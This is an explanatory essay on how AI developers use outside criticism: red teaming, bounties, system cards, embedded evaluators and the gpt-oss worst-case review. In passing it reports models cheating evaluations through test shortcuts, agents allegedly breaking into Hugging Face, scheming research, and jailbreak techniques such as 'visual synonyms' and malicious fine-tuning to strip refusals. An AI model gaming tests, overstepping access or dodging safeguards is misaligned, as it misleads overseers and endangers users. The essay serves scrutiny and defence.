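# How AI developers use criticism from security, journalism and safety-engineering professionals

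## Where outside professionals enter the development of an AI system

A general-purpose AI system is a chatbot, agent or similar program that people can use for many tasks in many fields, from drafting a contract to finding bugs in a web server. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most general-purpose systems run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. The developer is the company that trains the model and builds products on it. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Lawyers, nurses and programmers all use the same system, so its mistakes affect professions that already had rules about mistakes. People trained in such a field, called domain professionals here, are among the developers' regular critics.

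Security researchers, journalists and safety engineers mean different things by failure. For a security researcher, a system fails when somebody reads data or controls a machine that the security rules put off limits, and the weakness that lets them do it is called a vulnerability. In 2025 a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a sophisticated attacker could, under certain circumstances, have used them to take over the computer in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. For a journalist, a false claim is a failure, and so is a claim that nobody can trace to a source, even if it later turns out to be true. Safety engineers, who work in industries such as aviation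 and chemicals, look for hazards, meaning states of a whole system that can lead to harm whether or not any part has broken. A nurse relying on a chatbot without checking its answers might well count as a hazard, even if the chatbot works exactly as designed.

### What developers can still change, and at what cost

The timing of outside criticism matters almost as much as its content, because some parts of an AI system are fixed early and hard to change later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into six stages, though in practice they overlap.

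Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, which is the time to filter out private information or dangerous knowledge. Pre-training follows, the bulk training that gives the model its broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Acting on an outsider's objection to the training data is therefore very expensive once the run has finished, and the outsider will probably have to settle for a later fix.

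Developers usually correct a model's faults in post-training, when they train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that reward some outputs and penalise others. Post-training needs much less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. This process suits professional judgement well, because a security tester's successful attack or a lawyer's correction of an invented precedent can be used as an example or a rating in further training.

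Next the developer wraps the model in a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Staff can adjust a filter without retraining anything, so they can respond to a complaint quickly and fairly cheaply at this stage. But the model itself doesn't change, so a filter inside ChatGPT has no effect on another company's product that calls the same model, unless the developer puts one there too.

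A developer's options after release depend on how it releases the model. If people use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, collect complaints, retrain it lightly and connect it to databases of recent facts, all without repeating pre-training. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

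The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Monitoring after release is also worthwhile because of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

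### Five channels for criticism

AI developers receive criticism from outside professionals through paid testing before release, advisory councils, bug bounties, published studies, formal complaints and press reports. Of these critics, normally only the paid testers get to work on the model before the public does.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several forms of paid testing. Outside laboratories may run their own tests on an unreleased model. Reviewers may check the company's methods instead of repeating its experiments. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, because few outsiders have the infrastructure to retrain such a model into its most dangerous form and test it. Specialists may also try a model on realistic work. For GPT-5, a panel of experts used their own biological scenarios to test a version that never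 refuses a request, and scored how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, whose terms determine much of what the public learns.

Advisory councils work with developers over a longer period and don't have to test anything. OpenAI names two, a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and both inform its work on mental health and users' well-being. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the company follows their advice.

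A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting faults under published rules, and a one-off contest works similarly. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool to people who could find new vulnerabilities in its two gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, commended the company for inviting the public in but questioned the rules. The contest rewarded only faults that nobody had reported before, and it was unclear which faults OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Bounties in general have a similar weakness, because whoever writes the rules decides in advance what counts as a fault, and a professional whose complaint falls outside them earns nothing. When a model is downloadable, a prize-winning discovery can also improve the next model but cannot repair the copies already on other people's machines.

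Researchers can also publish without asking the developer. OpenAI's own staff cite the large literature on AI failures in law and medicine, including a 2024 article in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* on the legal "facts" that language models make up. A formal complaint goes to a body with power over the company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called that incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit is harder for a developer to ignore than a journal article, although the state's claims are still only allegations.

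Journalists reach the public fastest, often by reporting other people's criticism. When OpenAI announced that same month that assessors from four outside organisations would work inside the company, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could choose which of its staff some assessors spoke to. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. NPR's story, which Boise State Public Radio ran as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), relied on similar objections from AI safety researchers. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list.

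### How a red teaming campaign runs

Red teaming is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail before others do. The practice is older than AI. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2024) is the fullest public description of how the company organised them. The white paper was written by OpenAI employees, so it is a better guide to how a red-teaming campaign is meant to run than to how well such campaigns work.

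A testing campaign starts with a list of what might go wrong, who might be harmed and who might cause the harm. Staff make the first list because they have seen the early test results and know where the model has improved. The list determines which outside professionals they invite. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias, so it looked for other kinds of experience. Staff also consider testers' age, gender, education, languages and where they live. Outside testers can add to the list once they start work, but a profession may never be invited if nobody on staff thought of the risks it worries about.

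Then the developer has to pick a version of the model to hand over. Ahmad and colleagues compare four:

| What testers receive | What they can find out | The drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An early snapshot without safeguards | New abilities and raw risks, in time to inform the first rounds of post-training | It is awkward to use, may understate later abilities, and its safety behaviour differs from the final product's |
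| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Its safety behaviour still differs from the final product's |
| An unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | Whether filters and similar protections hold | It may lack the policy enforcement and monitoring of the live service |
| The released product | How the whole system stands up, including its tools and enforcement | Users already have it |

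Outside testers can be given a model early, when there is time to act on their findings, or late, when it is close to what users will get. If a tester finds a jailbreak (an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) in an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, two months of post-training may close that gap or open another before release, leaving the report out of date. A tester who gets the nearly finished product can describe what users will encounter, but by then post-training is largely over and the launch is close. The developer's remaining options are mostly to add a filter, delay the release or note the problem for the next model. One compromise is to provide access at both stages. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints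 and final launch candidates of its o3 model. This takes everyone more time, and problems found in the final candidates still come too late for much more than those limited fixes.

Testers receive instructions, access to the model and a format for their notes. Exploratory testers may choose what to try, while others work through set scenarios. They use the ordinary product, send requests by program, or work on a special platform that shows several answers side by side. OpenAI's testers usually record the exact prompt, the model's output, the category of problem, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and their reasons for choosing that level. The reasons are important because an engineer can't tell from a score alone why a doctor found a plausible answer alarming.

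After outside professionals report their findings, the company's staff check each example against existing policy and decide whether it is a violation. If no policy covers it, they must write one, change what they want the model to do, or leave things as they are. So a professional can prove that a model does something without the developer considering it a fault. When staff do accept a finding, they can turn it into a permanent test. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI staff used the testers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests. Such a test is probably the most valuable result of a testing campaign, because staff can rerun it on every later model with little extra work.

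Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a red-teaming campaign tests a system at only one point in time, costs a lot, and exposes testers to disturbing material. As models improve, judging their output takes more expertise, so fewer people are suitable testers. They also argue that red teaming needs thresholds set by people outside the company and some accountability for the risks it uncovers, neither of which the method itself provides.

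### System cards

Much of what the public knows about these campaigns comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI has published them for its major models since GPT-4 in 2023. A card may state which versions outsiders tested, what fields the testers came from and which examples influenced a decision. OpenAI's cards also summarise assessments by outside organisations. But the developer chooses what goes in. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the card for OpenAI's mid-2026 flagship model, the commentator thezvi remarked that many things in an Anthropic card are missing from an OpenAI one. If a card doesn't mention a test of news accuracy, for example, readers cannot tell whether nobody ran one or the developer left it out.

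### What developers have added since 2024

Much of the high-volume testing is now automated. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how one model can list forbidden goals while researchers train another to trick ChatGPT into carrying out each one. Researchers reward the attacking model for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts, since earlier automated attackers tended to repeat a few known tricks.

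When a model only answered questions, a tester could type a prompt and judge the reply. An agent's performance also depends on the software around it, which testers call the harness. This includes the agent's tools, memory and rules for retrying after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to report the harness, the budget and the exact claim they were testing, and to check whether the model cheated. Cheating can change the results a lot. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but the estimate fell to about 6 after METR's staff threw out successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Evaluators have also gained wider access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version and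 the model's raw written reasoning.

Most recently, outside professionals have begun to examine the company as well as the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, which no test of a single model before its launch would have covered. By October six METR employees had desks, computers and internal access at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, both in training and in internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of OpenAI's own post-training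 tests.

This brings outsiders in while the design can still change, which red teaming a finished product cannot do. But these outsiders are mostly AI specialists, and domain professionals have so far had little part in it. The nearest case at Anthropic is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. It has the lowest of three levels of access, at which an evaluator needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

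## The argument for relying on outside professionals, and the objections

Developers employ their own testers and can run automated tests by the thousand, so it isn't obvious why they should also listen to a security researcher or a reporter. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. People use general-purpose systems for work that already has professional standards.
2. Much of what professionals know about how that work goes wrong is tacit, meaning that they apply it without having written it down, and developers' tests leave it out.
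3. Some habits of security researchers, journalists and safety engineers carry over to AI. They assume that somebody is trying to break the system, check a claim against its source, and trace an accident back to the whole organisation.
4. A developer's own staff have blind spots, and commercial reasons not to look for some faults.

The conclusion is that developers should seek criticism from people in those fields who do not work for them. The first three premises only give a developer a reason to consult professionals, which it could do by hiring some. For example, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicians on Microsoft's staff checked the marking of its diagnostic system's answers. The case for going outside the company therefore depends on the fourth premise.

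### When the model outscores the professional

A sceptic can easily accept the first premise as a description of how people use AI and still object that the old standards no longer matter much, because models now do some of the work better than the people who set those standards. For example, the sceptic might ask why a doctor should mark the answers of a system that diagnoses illness better than the doctor does.

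Good evidence from medicine supports the objection. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. The system got 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right and the physicians 36.1%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). On emergency cases the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers an April study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which had a similar result.

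The 2025 paper by Nori and colleagues, on an earlier version of the system, describes how the hard test works. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second model has the full case file and reveals a result only when the diagnostician asks for it. A third model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct.

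The score leaves out some facts about the doctors. Hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, and the study tested neither, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Each physician worked alone with reference materials, and nobody has shown what a hospital team would score. In the 2025 version, Microsoft barred physicians from using search engines or any other outside source, and they averaged only 20%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the human score clearly depends a good deal on what the rules allow.

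The 2025 test also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. That is a serious gap, since many people who visit a doctor have nothing much wrong with them. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are more ordinary but still selected. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), they all came from patients whom a hospital had admitted with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of these cases corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If an answer key contains errors like these, a system can lose marks for a correct diagnosis or gain them by repeating the hospital's mistake. The test also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure whether the treatment was safe or the patient recovered.

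Google has tried a different system, AMIE, on real patients. It interviewed 98 people in writing before their appointments at a Boston clinic, while a doctor watched every conversation. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the doctors' final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Evaluators who didn't know who wrote each treatment plan rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE was at a disadvantage because it lacked complete medical records and could not examine patients. Still, a practical plan is much of what patients want from a doctor, and a diagnosis score doesn't measure it.

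None of this restores the physicians' lead in diagnosis, and I would not bet on generalists regaining it.

The test itself also depends on professionals, who can be the right people to decide what counts as doing a task well even when a machine does it better. Physicians wrote the rules for what the second model may reveal and the scale the third model uses for marking. A panel of physicians also checked 508 of the second model's replies for hints that gave the answer away and flagged eight as possible problems.

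Experts also disagree, which makes it harder to speak of one professional standard. Some of this disagreement is only about words. Two doctors may give the same heart infection different names and then treat it identically, so markers using the scale judge whether a wrong detail would change the patient's care. When doctors would choose different treatments, no marking scale can settle the disagreement. The developer then has to pick a side or train the model to tell users that doctors disagree, and the second option requires asking more than one doctor.

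### A team that tried to collect tacit knowledge

The most detailed evidence on the second premise is *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), an ethnographic study of a three-person team at a private US university. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot to advise teaching staff on classroom problems, and its domain experts were consultants and other specialists in teaching. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, the first author attended the team's meetings, read its messages and logged 70.8 hours of observation. She also interviewed the developers and the experts.

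The team first wanted to record real consultations. But lecturers sometimes bring the consultants problems that could damage their careers, and the developers learned that recording might drive lecturers away, so they couldn't get the most useful conversations. They staged a few consultations instead, with four participants, and got too little material, most of it messy.

Next they built a simulator in which a chatbot played a lecturer with a problem and experts typed replies. Eighteen paid experts produced more than 130 conversations this way, but their short replies left out much of the reasoning behind their advice. The work was also repetitive. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting, and worried about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might replace consultants.

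Since 130 conversations were too few for training, the team had a model generate 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style. The team had no time to check these directly, and looked only at the chatbot's output after training on them.

The experts had their greatest influence on the marking criteria, which another language model was meant to apply automatically. The developers had drafted the criteria from online guides to good teaching advice and found them generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops with two experts in each. The experts kept losing track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria, and they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the scores move. They made mostly small edits. The team then asked experts to grade whole conversations, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over, reasoning that by now they knew roughly how an expert would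 judge.

This is decent evidence that the developers lacked knowledge they needed, because they said so and kept going back for it. It is much weaker evidence that consulting experts improved the chatbot. Szymanski and colleagues did not compare versions built with and without expert help. They also followed only one team, and stopped before the chatbot was in regular use. The only figure for improvement, that expert criteria could raise the chatbot's rating from six out of ten to nine, was the project manager's guess. A company might well find it harder to work with experts, since these experts said they trusted the project because colleagues ran it.

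Szymanski and colleagues draw three lessons. Developers should give experts ways to show their reasoning, such as thinking aloud while they work. They should teach experts enough about AI to understand the task, and recognise that the experts' jobs are changing. Finally, they should say in advance how they will use what experts contribute, and let them review it as the system develops.

Defenders of automated testing could point out that, in the same case, a model wrote 1,000 conversations while 18 people wrote 130, and that models don't get bored. This is a reasonable argument, and it gets stronger as models learn more of each profession's written knowledge. A strong model could probably list many ways for a teaching consultation to go wrong. But generated tests tend to resemble the examples they start from. If no expert conversation included a lecturer in real trouble, the synthetic ones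 probably didn't either. The automated marker's scores could also shift when the developers reworded its instructions. The second premise is therefore strongest where knowledge is confidential or unwritten, and weak for anything in a textbook.

### Borrowed habits, and experts who are new to AI

Red teaming shows that a professional practice can move into AI. Military planners used it to attack their own plans as an enemy would, security teams adopted it for computer networks, and AI developers took it from them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use collections of test prompts for red teaming. They found that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook who uses the system and in what setting. They trace part of the problem to the military and security tradition, which treats harm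 as something a hostile person does.

AI can cause harm without an attacker. One clinician feared that a patient had become anxious after seeing lymphoma, a cancer, on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. A security researcher would find no intruder, and a journalist might find the list accurate. A safety engineer would be more likely to ask why a worried person saw the list before talking to a doctor, although specialists dispute how far safety engineering applies to AI. Because each profession may miss problems that another would notice, developers have reason to invite critics from several.

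The professional habit of checking claims against evidence carries over easily to AI systems. The clinicians who watched AMIE's 98 conversations never had to stop one for safety, but they caught one hallucination (information the system had made up) and stepped in to clarify medical points in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. People who don't habitually ask where a claim came from can easily miss a fluent false statement.

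MAI-DxO also shows how a habit borrowed from medicine can help a model. It has one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another questions expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

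The benefit shrinks as models improve, though, so teaching a model to reason like a professional may soon be worth little. In the *Science* study, the panel raised the accuracy of Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model from 46.4% to nearly 69%, according to UA.News. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the panel and gained only about four points with it, though tests cost about $3,000 less per case. The panel made no significant difference on emergency cases.

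A further objection to the third premise is that many experts don't understand AI well enough to judge it. The teaching experts' confusion in the workshops supports this, but what confused them was writing instructions for an automated marker, which would be an unfamiliar task for anyone. They began to understand it once they saw sample scores with the marker's explanations, and they could recognise bad teaching advice without that help. Developers can ask professionals to judge what a system does and leave engineers to work out why. This division of labour stops working when a critic also prescribes the repair. For example, a reporter who finds an invented quotation may expect the company to delete it, as if the model were a database, but the model has no stored entry to delete.

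### Whether insiders can check themselves

The dispute over the fourth premise is sharpest in AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, including catastrophes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* presents the views of both critics and defenders of the field. Transformer's main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research the article criticises.

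The simplest charge is commercial pressure. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. Researchers who expect a refusal may never start the project. This is one person's account of one company, but the same incentive is plausible at any business that sells the product its researchers study.

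Critics also say that leaving the companies doesn't solve the problem, because researchers at independent nonprofits often share funders, friends and partners with the people they are checking. Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists' hopes influenced what they saw. They worried that safety researchers, who already fear rogue AI, would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. This bias could lead safety researchers to exaggerate danger, while commercial pressure could lead company staff to hide it.

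The defenders' main argument is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they don't have time to write. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said that working with people he already knows is much easier than vetting strangers. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The insiders can also fairly say that they were early, since most academics dismissed their worries as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

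Krueger's point is the hardest for critics to answer, because it shows that credentialed outsiders can all be wrong together. The need for speed is a good reason not to wait for a journal, but a poor reason not to consult a nurse. The 21 physicians in Microsoft's 2025 study made 764 diagnoses at an average of 11.8 minutes each, or about 150 hours of work, and the teaching workshops used nine hours of experts' time. Both are very short compared with the weeks or months that pre-training takes. Following real patients takes much longer. AMIE's trial ran from April to November 2025, and the results appeared in October 2026. A developer that wants evidence of that kind must either delay a release or accept that the evidence will describe an older system.

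Outside professionals have their own interests too. The consultant with the tips and tricks had a job to protect, and a magazine whose owner is suing a developer has a reason to find fault with that developer. But their interests differ from the developer's, so they are less likely to overlook what the developer overlooks. A developer can also try to reproduce a reported fault, which makes the critic's motives less important.

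### What remains of the argument

After the objections, the argument still supports using outside professionals, but in a narrower role than the four premises suggest. They would say what should count as a failure in their field, including harms the developer never thought to test for, and check the answers that its tests treat as correct. Automated tests could then look for those failures in every new model. The professionals need not be better than the model at the work, and they cannot test as much as automated systems can. Hired professionals could do much of this, but a developer needs outsiders when finding a fault would lose it money or embarrass it, because that is when its own staff have the most reason to stay quiet.

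This version of the argument would fail if models could reliably find the faults that professionals report, and find them first. A developer could test that by giving the same unreleased system to a strong model and a panel of outside professionals and comparing the faults each finds.

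## What it means for criticism to change a system

A professional can be right about a fault, report it, get a polite reply and find the same fault in the next version. So it isn't enough to ask whether a developer listened. Criticism passes through up to four stages, and it can stop at any of them:

1. The developer hears the criticism, meaning that it reaches somebody there who could act on it.
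2. The developer answers, replying to the critic with reasons. The reply may be a refusal.
3. The developer adopts the criticism by changing something because of it, such as the training examples, a filter, a test or a written policy.
4. The change is effective, so that the fault becomes rarer or does less harm.

Each stage needs its own evidence. A list of consulted experts in a system card is enough to show that the developer heard them, and if the developer answered, there is usually a document recording it. Adoption is harder to establish because it means the criticism led to a change the developer would not have made anyway. Companies tend to have several reasons for what they do, so outsiders can seldom be sure that criticism caused a change. To show that a change was effective, somebody has to measure the fault before and after, preferably on examples the developer didn't train on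 and with nothing to gain from the result.

A company can answer criticism by giving good reasons for not changing its system. That may be the right outcome, since critics can be wrong. A company can also fix a fault quietly without replying to the person who found it.

Two findings from OpenAI's red teaming led it to change its systems, but published results show how well the change worked for only one. Testers of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI limited the model to a set of approved voices and added a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) to cut off any reply that drifted from them. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Testers of the DALL-E image generators found that they could get sexual images past the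 filters with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden thing but doesn't name it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the filters before release, but they give no figure for how many such prompts still worked.

### Consultation for show

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, wrote the best-known criticism of officials who consult the public for show. Her 1969 article examined how American cities involved residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, and it arranged participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or treat their objections as a problem to cure. Arnstein considered the next three, informing, consultation and placation, to be tokenism because residents may speak but cannot make anybody act. Residents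 get a real share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Placation is the rung that most resembles an AI developer's advisory council. Officials put a few hand-picked residents on a board and let them advise, but keep the right to judge their advice.

Arnstein's ladder ranks arrangements by who holds power, whereas the four stages describe what happened to the system, so an arrangement can rank high on one and low on the other. A developer might follow all the advice of a council that has no power, or a regulator might compel a useless change. But power determines the outcome when a developer and its critics disagree about a burdensome change. Whether a developer follows easy advice therefore reveals little about how much influence the advisers have.

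Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) raised a similar worry about testing in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six red-teaming exercises, five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often didn't describe their repairs, and there was no standard for reporting whether a repair worked, so it was often hard to tell whether the risk had been properly addressed. In half the cases, the public never saw a specific example of the bad behaviour. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

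Nobody cancelled a release, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer that has repaired a fault can reasonably launch. Six early cases, drawn from what companies chose to publish, also can't show how often repairs fail. Feffer and colleagues found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so it was more than theatre.

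Their point about missing records is stronger. They want whoever runs an exercise to state afterwards how the developer will judge whether a repair works, who is responsible for making it, and who will hold that person to account. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a criticism the developer adopted also made the system safer. They also point out that outside testers may be more willing than a company's own staff to recommend blocking a release, but usually don't have the power to block it.

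### Eleven of 22 recommendations

The August 2025 review of gpt-oss is a rare case in which both the developer and one of its critics published counts of how the advice was handled. Since anyone can download the gpt-oss models and train them further, testing only the released versions would reveal little about what a determined attacker could turn them into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff took the role of an attacker, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the larger model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biology questions with a web browser, and separately on hacking contests. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not have built such a model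 from scratch. They wanted to know whether the result would count as "High" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They concluded that the attacker's version did not reach High, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang checked the method as outside reviewers. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the people who had done the work. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent and 2 of the 10 less urgent ones.

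METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 8, including 5 of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one. METR read OpenAI's model card as claiming 9, so the dispute is probably about that partly addressed item.

The two sets of figures seem inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and 6 of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers would have made only 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI probably merged some overlapping requests or sorted them differently. Neither organisation published all 22, so outsiders can't check the fraction.

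Several of the urgent requests concerned one test, ProtocolQA, in which a model is given a published laboratory procedure with a mistake in it, along with the failed result, and must say how to fix the procedure. METR cared about this test because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not already beaten the expert baseline. If the imitation attacker had neglected this skill, a dangerous model might have looked safe.

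OpenAI responded in several ways:

- It had o3 insert mistakes into procedures from the internet, and trained the attacker's model to find them.
- It reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, since an earlier version had overstated their performance.
- It added a test that no model could have seen before, with 156 questions on 52 procedures that scientists had written down from their own laboratory work.

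The attacker's model was still worse than the experts at correcting procedures. On the new test, no model reached 36.4%, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of human experts.

The reviewers criticized the tests because they might miss a danger, so an effective change would make the tests more likely to find it. By that standard the extra training was a real improvement, because the company's conclusion held up against a harder attempt to disprove it. OpenAI ran most of this work itself, but SecureBio independently tested the attacker's model and found it generally better than DeepSeek R1, then a leading downloadable model, but less reliable than o3. METR also judged some items generously. It had asked for plots for both biology and hacking showing how scores change when a model gets more computing time per question, and it counted the request as implemented after finding them for one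 evaluation.

OpenAI refused three urgent recommendations and published its reasons. One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further benefit. Another recommendation was to compare how open and closed models perform when refusals count as zero. OpenAI said that closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

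The third recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. METR had asked OpenAI to run more checks on the same test and to justify including it. OpenAI could not have followed both pieces of advice, so a developer that doesn't adopt every recommendation isn't necessarily acting in bad faith. OpenAI gave no public explanation for passing over 8 less urgent recommendations, although METR says that OpenAI gave it reasons for rejecting the ones METR had made.

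### Why the thresholds stayed secret

The sixth urgent item was a request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI listed it as implemented because it had clarified its wording. In the published paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the decision as "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR thought this too vague and raised the matter again. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds written down in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

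The secrecy matters because o3 beat the experts on three of four tests and still didn't count as High. A reader who knows every score in the model card therefore can't tell which score would have changed the rating.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's framework treats scores as indications and leaves the decision to the company's overall judgement, so publishing a firm number would bind the company more than its own rules do. The terms of the review also worked against METR. Recommendations were in scope only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities, and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A company can add training data in that time, but deciding which risks it will accept and disclosing that limit takes longer and involves people well above the research team. OpenAI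 also declared wider changes to its criteria out of scope for the release.

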